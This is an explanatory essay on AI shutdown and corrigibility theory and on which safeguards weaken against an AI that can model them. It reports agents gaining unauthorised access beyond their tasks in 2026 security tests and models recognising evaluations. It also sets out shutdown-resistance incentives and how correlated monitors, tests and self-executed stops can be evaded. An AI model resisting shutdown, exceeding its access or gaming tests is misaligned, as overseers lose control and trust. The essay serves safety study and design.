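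If the machine can tell the person which code it has, the person can decide correctly every time, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. In some games, however, giving the person more information, or allowing the two sides a limited exchange of messages, makes the machine wait less often under the best joint policy. The joint result never gets worse, but a designer who measures safety by how often the machine defers would conclude that safety had declined.

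This version still assumes that the machine and the person share interests, that feedback takes no time or effort, that the person is rational, and that there is only one decision. An operator who sees a machine bypass the switch also cannot tell from that alone whether it had better information or bad values, so a company would have good reason to require the machine to wait, even if it performed somewhat worse as a result.

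### What interruptions teach a learning machine

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without any theory of what people value. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner only wanted to keep it dry.

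Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of a feature of the warehouse. Whether the robot learns from it then depends on the learning rule. Both of the standard rules they compare estimate an action's value from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best action available next. Outside, the best action is to carry a box, so the estimate stays at 1 even if a person often prevents it.
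- **Sarsa** uses the value of the action that actually follows. Half the time this is a shutdown, so the estimate falls to 0.5.

These figures ignore walking time and the discount that both rules apply to later rewards. The Q-learning robot keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action its normal policy would have chosen, instead of the one the person imposed.

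"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa eventually behave as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proof requires a finite environment in which the machine can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions could prevent it from trying some actions, so the stop button must sometimes fail during learning. Under one proposed schedule for these failures, with its constant set to 1, the machine would still ignore about 7 percent of button presses after a million steps. A smaller constant would reduce this but also slow exploration. No safety engineer would accept such a stop button on an industrial press. A designer could instead finish the training first and then add a button that always works.

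A machine that disregards interruptions doesn't prepare for them either. Orseau and Armstrong note that if an operator stops a machine every night at 2 a.m., the machine should put its work in order beforehand, and that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution.

### Why a reward for shutting down fails

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. For a machine with a shutdown button, they set five conditions:

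1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. Any machines or programs it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

One simple idea is to reward the machine for shutting down on command. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, there is an even chance that somebody will press the button, and it costs the machine 1 point to block the button or to press it:

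| Reward for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the machine blocks the shutdown button. If it is too high, the machine presses the button or, if it can't reach it, might do something harmful so that people will press it. Only a reward close to the value of normal operation avoids both problems, and that value changes. If an unexpected opportunity raised the value from 10 to 20, a machine with a shutdown reward of 10 would get 15 by leaving the button alone and 19 by blocking it.

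Utility indifference, a method from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. When somebody presses the button, the machine receives the value of shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

A correction to the machine's goal can make being stopped and carrying on worth the same to it on average, so it will make no effort to bring about either. One failure that Soares and colleagues identify is that the machine will also make no effort to keep its creations under control. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will leave out the shutdown command whenever that saves even slight effort, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses by doing so.

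The machine may also press the button to avoid bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same 10 after tails. The machine builds the arm because it then gets 10 points either way.

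Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a machine with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalty does not cover. They consider it unwise to build a machine that has an incentive to resist its makers but cannot, and would remove the incentive instead. ISO 12100 likewise puts inherently safe design before safeguards. But a designer who cannot remove a hazard still has to guard against it, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no design that meets all five conditions.

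Even the first condition is hard to define. A machine halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping immediately. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes the machine's decision to obey from the actual shutdown, which includes shutting down any agents it has created.

### A machine with no preference about when it stops

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that under some harmless-looking conditions, machines will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. One of the conditions is that the machine can rank all its options. If it ranks a shorter and a longer run before shutdown equally, the slightest improvement to the longer run makes it prefer that one, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

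Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training machines to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. A machine prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. People, too, sometimes have preferences between some options but not others. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

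With some further conditions, such a machine adds up the value of each possible run length and ignores how likely each one is. Suppose a run that ends at noon is worth 4 and one that ends in the evening is worth 10. Tampering with the button costs 1 point either way and cuts the chance of a noon shutdown from 50 to 1 percent:

| | Leave the button alone | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.94 |
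| Thornley's machine | 4 + 10 = 14 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

Unlike the ordinary machine, Thornley's does not tamper. The proposal's main attraction is that this holds even if the machine's other goals are bad. Some philosophers object that a trader could use a series of trades to exploit the machine's incomplete preferences and make it pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the machine can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

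Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method for this. The machine plays a series of similar rounds without remembering earlier ones, and gets less reward for a run length the more often it has already chosen it. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it. The researchers trained small networks to collect coins on grids of up to five by five squares, where a button delays shutdown, and fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of such grids. On new tasks, the language model scored 0.96 for randomness in choosing lengths, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. It scored 1.0 for usefulness, the share of the available coins it collected for the length it had chosen. The small networks scored about 0.75 on both.

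Thorstad objects that a machine can be fully useful by this definition and still collect less than an ordinary one. In one of the written tasks, the machine can collect a coin worth 2 in the time available, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. A machine with top scores on both measures takes each option half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary machine gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the first machine would average 51 and the ordinary one would get 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but argue that a machine that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown. The loss seems acceptable for most businesses, since the owner can decide how long the machine runs.

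Thorstad's other objection is that the 2024 theorem describes what a machine does before anybody has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something off the pavement and still drop it on command. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so a machine that cares at all about people's wishes may comply. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the theorem shows that resistance is likely. But the objection depends on the machine caring about those wishes and interpreting the request correctly, and Carey's faulty machine does not value things as the person does.

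### Other proposals since 2025

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates, so the designer need not first get the machine to value the right things. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of values that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that these values are ranked lexicographically, so a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. A robot's safety signals similarly take priority over its task program. The guarantee holds only for a machine that really has these values in this order.

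*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person whose wishes it has to infer. It combines ideas that others had proposed separately. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows the limits of learning a person's goal by watching them. Suppose one goal has a single best action and another has two, one of which is the same action. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing a perfectly rational person take the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only to two thirds.

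*The Oversight Game* studies when to use limited human oversight, leaving aside people's hidden wishes. Its setting is closer to that of a company whose staff can review only a few dozen of an agent's actions a day.

### Do language-model agents fit these theories?

Most of the theories describe a machine that calculates the value of each option and takes the best one. A language-model agent makes plans, but nobody writes down its values as a formula, so a designer has nowhere to insert the correction that utility indifference requires. Cullen and colleagues consider many of the proposals hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents. Orseau and Armstrong proved their results for Q-learning and Sarsa, but were unsure whether their approach would extend to methods that adjust a machine's policy directly, which developers commonly use to fine-tune language models.

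Thorstad also criticises an assumption about learning in a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which predicts that machines will often avoid shutdown in situations they never met in training. The theorem assumes that training leaves behaviour in new situations completely open, so learning not to steal garden snakes would make a model no less likely to steal an albino one. Language models do apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly.

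An agent can also ignore a stop for reasons that none of these theories cover. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails had lost its instruction to wait, so its behaviour can be explained without incentives. The theories are most useful for identifying designs that would give a capable planner a reason to resist, such as a fixed reward for finishing the task. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models resist, such as those in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests.

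Training may matter more than any formula for getting a machine to accept being stopped. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that if developers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility may become a stable habit. The argument is plausible, and such training is much easier to try than rewriting a machine's preferences. But it rests on an unproven prediction about what training produces, and developers can test the habit only in situations they have thought of.

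## Which safeguards weaken when an opponent can model them?

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to attack the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers monitor the process, which other systems run, and shut it down in an emergency, much as a robot's safety controller stops the arm when somebody opens a door. Most factory safeguards protect people from machines that break and from workers in a hurry, but Triton's makers had studied the safeguard. An AI system that plans might be able to study the limits placed on it in the same way.

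### An attack on a safety system

According to a notice from IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, the attackers built Triton for one model of safety controller and a narrow range of versions of its internal software. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute that the Russian government controls. A US indictment of one of the institute's employees does not name the plant, but Hart Energy, a trade publisher, links the case to the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia.

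The controllers protected equipment for managing burners and recovering sulfur. The security news site Dark Reading reports that a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. Instead, the breach caused the safety system to shut the plant down automatically, according to Fortune (2022). The plant reached a safe state, but presumably only because the controllers registered the malware's interference as a fault. A more careful attack might have left them unable to act while they appeared to work normally.

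Disabling a safety controller does not cause an accident by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes the US government's industrial security team as noting that a correctly functioning process keeps working without its safety system. The team worried about a second attack that disturbed the process at the same time.

Suppose a process goes out of bounds by accident once every ten years, and its safety system is out of action 0.44 percent of the time, like the single channel tested once a year. If the two events are unrelated, they coincide about once every 2,300 years. An attacker who controls both can make them coincide at any time.

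CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the Triton malware under another name, warned that such malware could interfere with a plant's ability to fail safely. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek. After Triton, engineers could no longer assume that the safety controller would keep working when attackers had taken over everything else. SecurityWeek also reports that the group went on to target different safety systems in other parts of the world. Unlike a faulty relay, attackers can use what they learn at one plant to attack the next.

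### Blind faults and chosen ones

Safety engineering deals mainly with faults, which aren't timed to do harm. A contactor welds shut because of wear and high current, whether or not anybody is about to open the door. Engineers can therefore estimate how often it happens and multiply that by how often somebody needs the door to work. Security engineering deals with opponents, who choose when to attack, look for the weakest part, and try again if they fail. Attacks have no natural hourly rate, because their likelihood depends on what the opponent wants, what they have found out, and what they would have to spend or risk in an attempt.

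Workers who defeat safeguards are somewhere in between. They also choose where to act, but usually they only want to finish a job, so a riveted actuator or a better operating mode may be enough to deter them.

Safety standards have begun to cover security. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, has required a security risk assessment since 2016. For machines, ISO 10218 and the EU's Machinery Regulation now have cybersecurity requirements. Usually the engineer first protects the safety function against tampering and then calculates its performance level as before, so the calculated level is valid only as long as the protection works.

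This arrangement assumes that the opponent is outside the machine, but a learned controller is part of the machine and is already connected to the motors. The Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes to settings covers only part of this problem. The performance levels behind the safeguards still assume that faults are not chosen to defeat them. If the machine itself is the opponent, several assumptions behind those levels fail.

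### Two checks with the same gap

Two channels are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose two programs check an AI agent's payments, and each misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful payment in 10,000 gets past both. This estimate is right for an agent that makes random mistakes.

An agent that wanted a harmful payment to go through would look for the kind that both programs miss. If it manages this in a share *q* of its attempts and otherwise picks harmful payments at random, then:

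share missed by both = q + (1 − q) × 0.0001

| Attempts aimed at the shared gap | Missed by both programs | Compared with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 1% | 1.01% | 101 times |
| 10% | 10.01% | 1,001 times |
| All | 100% | 10,000 times |

If an agent finds the gap in one attempt out of a hundred, the two programs are already about as weak as one. In reliability engineering terms, β, the share of failures that have a common cause, tends towards one as the opponent learns more. ISO 13849-1 lets designers assume a β of 2 percent for a circuit with enough protective measures, but that figure would be meaningless here because none of those measures was meant to stop anyone from looking for a shared weakness.

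Timing makes this worse. The unavailability formula averages over a year because an accidental fault coincides with the moment somebody needs the safeguard only by chance. An opponent who can detect when a channel is down will wait until then to act.

A second channel can still help if it works differently. Suppose the company replaces one of the two programs with a bank rule that rejects any payment over $50. The agent may still find a payment that the remaining program misses, but that payment cannot exceed $50, so little harm can get past both checks. Against an opponent, the amount of harm that can get past both checks matters more than how rarely each one fails.

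### Tests that the machine can recognise

A technician tests a light curtain by putting a rod through the beams. The curtain reacts to the rod as it would to a finger, so the test is good evidence of how the curtain will behave in service. Some machines behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during a test. Engineers had written that deception into the program, but an AI system may learn to tell tests from real use without anybody intending it.

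Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models before release.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act on the suspicion. In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit, the model's awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes these figures from Anthropic's documentation.

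How much a model's awareness of being tested matters depends on how it changes the model's behavior. In the worst case, the model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose such a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of real situations, and equally often in tests it doesn't suspect. If it suspects 43 percent of tests, testers will see violations in 5.7 percent of them. If it suspects 96 percent, they will see violations in only 0.4 percent, and the true rate is 25 times as high.

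A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in service if it believes nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5, an earlier model, often justified harmful actions by claiming that the people affected were simulated. But its reasons for this claim were invalid, and it often acted the same way in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model called the test a simulation.

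Cheema's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic has not estimated the size or even the direction of the effect. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect, and more tests of the same kind do not help. If a system behaves differently when it suspects a test, even a billion clean hours of testing would reveal little about how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

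### Routes that nobody listed

A robot cell measuring 10 by 10 metres has a 40-metre perimeter. A fence with an 80-centimetre gap still covers 98 percent of it, and would nearly always protect somebody who stumbled at a random spot along it. But somebody trying to get in would use the gap every time, so the fence's coverage hardly matters against an opponent as long as one opening remains.

Several AI agents found openings in 2026, all in situations where their operators had expected them to stay within a task:

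- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.
- In 9 of 43 test runs at AISI, Mythos 5 took actions beyond its task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
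- OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
- Thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May, against their instructions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

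In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during tests.

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The isolation existed only in the instructions, which, like a warning sign on a machine, could not block access. If somebody had tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run, as a mechanic tries the start button after a lockout, they would probably have found the mistake.

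AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In both cases, the testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking. A developer who tests dangerous abilities may have to remove the safeguards that protect everyone else, so the test environment needs stronger limits than ordinary use does. Robot maintenance poses a similar problem, because people often have to work inside the fence.

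None of these cases shows an AI system working against people for reasons of its own. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes misbehaviour aimed at completing the user's task, and the company's monitoring found no evasion of oversight. On this evidence, current agents are more like the operator who unscrews a door switch to get a job done than like the makers of Triton. But an agent with an ordinary task can still work against a particular limit that gets in its way.

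An agent also searches much faster than an operator. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a gap. An operator making one attempt a minute would need about a week on average, while an agent making 20 a second would need about eight minutes. If the first refused attempt stopped the agent until somebody deliberately reset the system, the agent would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding the gap before somebody looked at what it was doing.

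### A machine that can influence its supervisors

A robot arm's program cannot alter the sensors that its safety controller uses to enforce a speed limit, and the arm cannot persuade the controller to lift the limit or an engineer to change the settings. Attackers used the Triton malware to get around this kind of separation by changing the program inside a safety controller. An AI system with access to its own permissions, logs or monitoring software might do something similar without outside help.

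The simplest remedy is to keep these settings on a separate system for which the agent has no credentials.

Influence through words is harder to prevent. Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. This is often useful, but a monitor that relies on the reasoning text is like a speed limiter that reads the commanded speed instead of the arm's actual speed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder. A record of what the agent did is therefore better evidence than its explanation, provided the agent cannot edit the record.

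AISI's results suggest that monitoring AI systems will become harder, though they don't mean it has stopped working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. A monitor can measure a press brake's stopping times for years without the brake's wear becoming harder to detect, but nobody can assume that AI systems won't get better at hiding problems from one model to the next.

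Monitoring can also miss incidents that nobody tried to hide. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set containing a fourth incident, which happened in January and was found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity, which suggests that such incidents are rare. However, a Claude model did the second stage of the scan, so any blind spot it shared with the models it was reviewing would have been a common cause of failure.

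### Which safeguards suffer least

The more a safeguard depends on the system's own behaviour, or on information that the system supplies, the more it loses against an opponent. The following order is a judgement from the arguments above, since nobody has measured it:

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Loss against a system that models it |
|---|---|---|
| Access the system never received | Nobody grants the access later or overlooks another route | Small |
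| Physical isolation | People keep the connection open-circuited and check that it is | Small |
| A cap or speed limit enforced from outside | The settings are right and cover every route | Moderate |
| Approval by a person | The person has accurate information and time to check it | Large |
| Monitoring | Harmful actions leave signs that the monitor recognises | Large |
| Testing before release | The system behaves in service as it did in the test | Large |
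| A stop that the system must carry out itself | The system complies | Very large |

Removing access comes first because an agent that understands why it isn't allowed to delete a database still lacks the permission to do it. The agent can look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a forgotten token, or ask somebody for access. But either approach works only if a person makes a mistake, and the owner can search for such mistakes in advance.

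Physical isolation is nearly as good. A program cannot send data over a missing cable or draw power through an open switch, however well it understands the safeguard. The weak point of isolation is the people who have to verify it, resist requests to end it, and eventually read what the system has produced. An isolated system can still put a harmful error into a report that its owner acts on.

An external cap on payments or actions is less certain to work, because the agent may find a way to get the same result without counting towards the cap. For example, a limit on payments does not stop an agent from committing money by signing contracts. The cap still holds for the actions it covers, whatever the agent wants.

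Testing and monitoring weaken more because they rely on evidence from behaviour, which a system that models them might change to suit. They remain valuable against mistakes and against systems that do not try to hide anything, which so far seem to be the usual case. A designer should not count them as two independent channels when both depend on the system behaving naturally.

The off-switch game suggests that a stop the system must carry out itself weakens the most, because the system may have a reason not to stop. An orderly stop, in which an agent first finishes or reverses its current transaction, has the same weakness until something outside the system cuts the agent off.

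### Can enough limits hold against a planner?

Supporters of capability limits can reply that a planner has limited powers. It has incomplete information about its safeguards, and trying to find out more may set off an alarm. Its owner needs to notice only one move. If the plan takes ten moves, each with a one-in-five chance of being noticed, the planner gets through all ten unnoticed only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰), and every move also has to succeed. UK AISI took this approach after its incident. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

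This is a good argument for using several different limits, but the 11 percent figure holds only if the alarms are unrelated and the planner cannot choose the moves they cover worst. If one administrator account controls all the alarms, the planner might need only one move instead of ten.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for running software). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement in the model's behavior, but it is not evidence that the limits have become stronger, because Mythos 5.2 mostly left the sandbox's deliberate openings alone. At 3.1 percent, an agent that met 100 such openings would still use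 about three of them. Mythos 5.2 also says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, so its rate outside tests may differ.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against harmful tendencies that run through all of a model's behaviour than against those that appear only in certain contexts. It considers catastrophic harm from context-specific tendencies "likely to be mitigated", even if it has not discovered them. For undiscovered tendencies that run through all behaviour, its estimate drops to "somewhat likely". The company also argues that a model with such pervasive tendencies very probably does not exist, so its case rests partly on alignment and not only on limits.

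The harder objection is that useful systems need the access that limits take away. Coding agents that can't change code and payment agents that can't make payments are of little use. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the potential harm from an agent's errors grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. In AISI's incident, for example, the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

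Limits also block legitimate work, so customers will always press for fewer blocks, much as machine operators press for fewer stops. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos for work that those safeguards would block. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early tests than those in the previous version, and that Anthropic considers them just as robust. If they are, the previous version was blocking a lot of harmless work.

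Still, people often grant more access than a task needs. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before the incident and no longer is. The institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring while tests run and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work. Its experience suggests that the objection holds for some access but not for much of the rest, and that an owner may learn which access a task needs only by removing it and seeing what stops working.

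An owner can at best limit the damage from the access that remains, instead of relying on the system's restraint. An agent that makes payments can work from an account with a small balance, and one that changes code can work on a copy until somebody has checked the result. This becomes harder as the work becomes more open-ended. An agent that runs a whole business would need authority to sign contracts, move large sums and negotiate with people, and the owner can't block the harm those powers could do without withholding the powers themselves.
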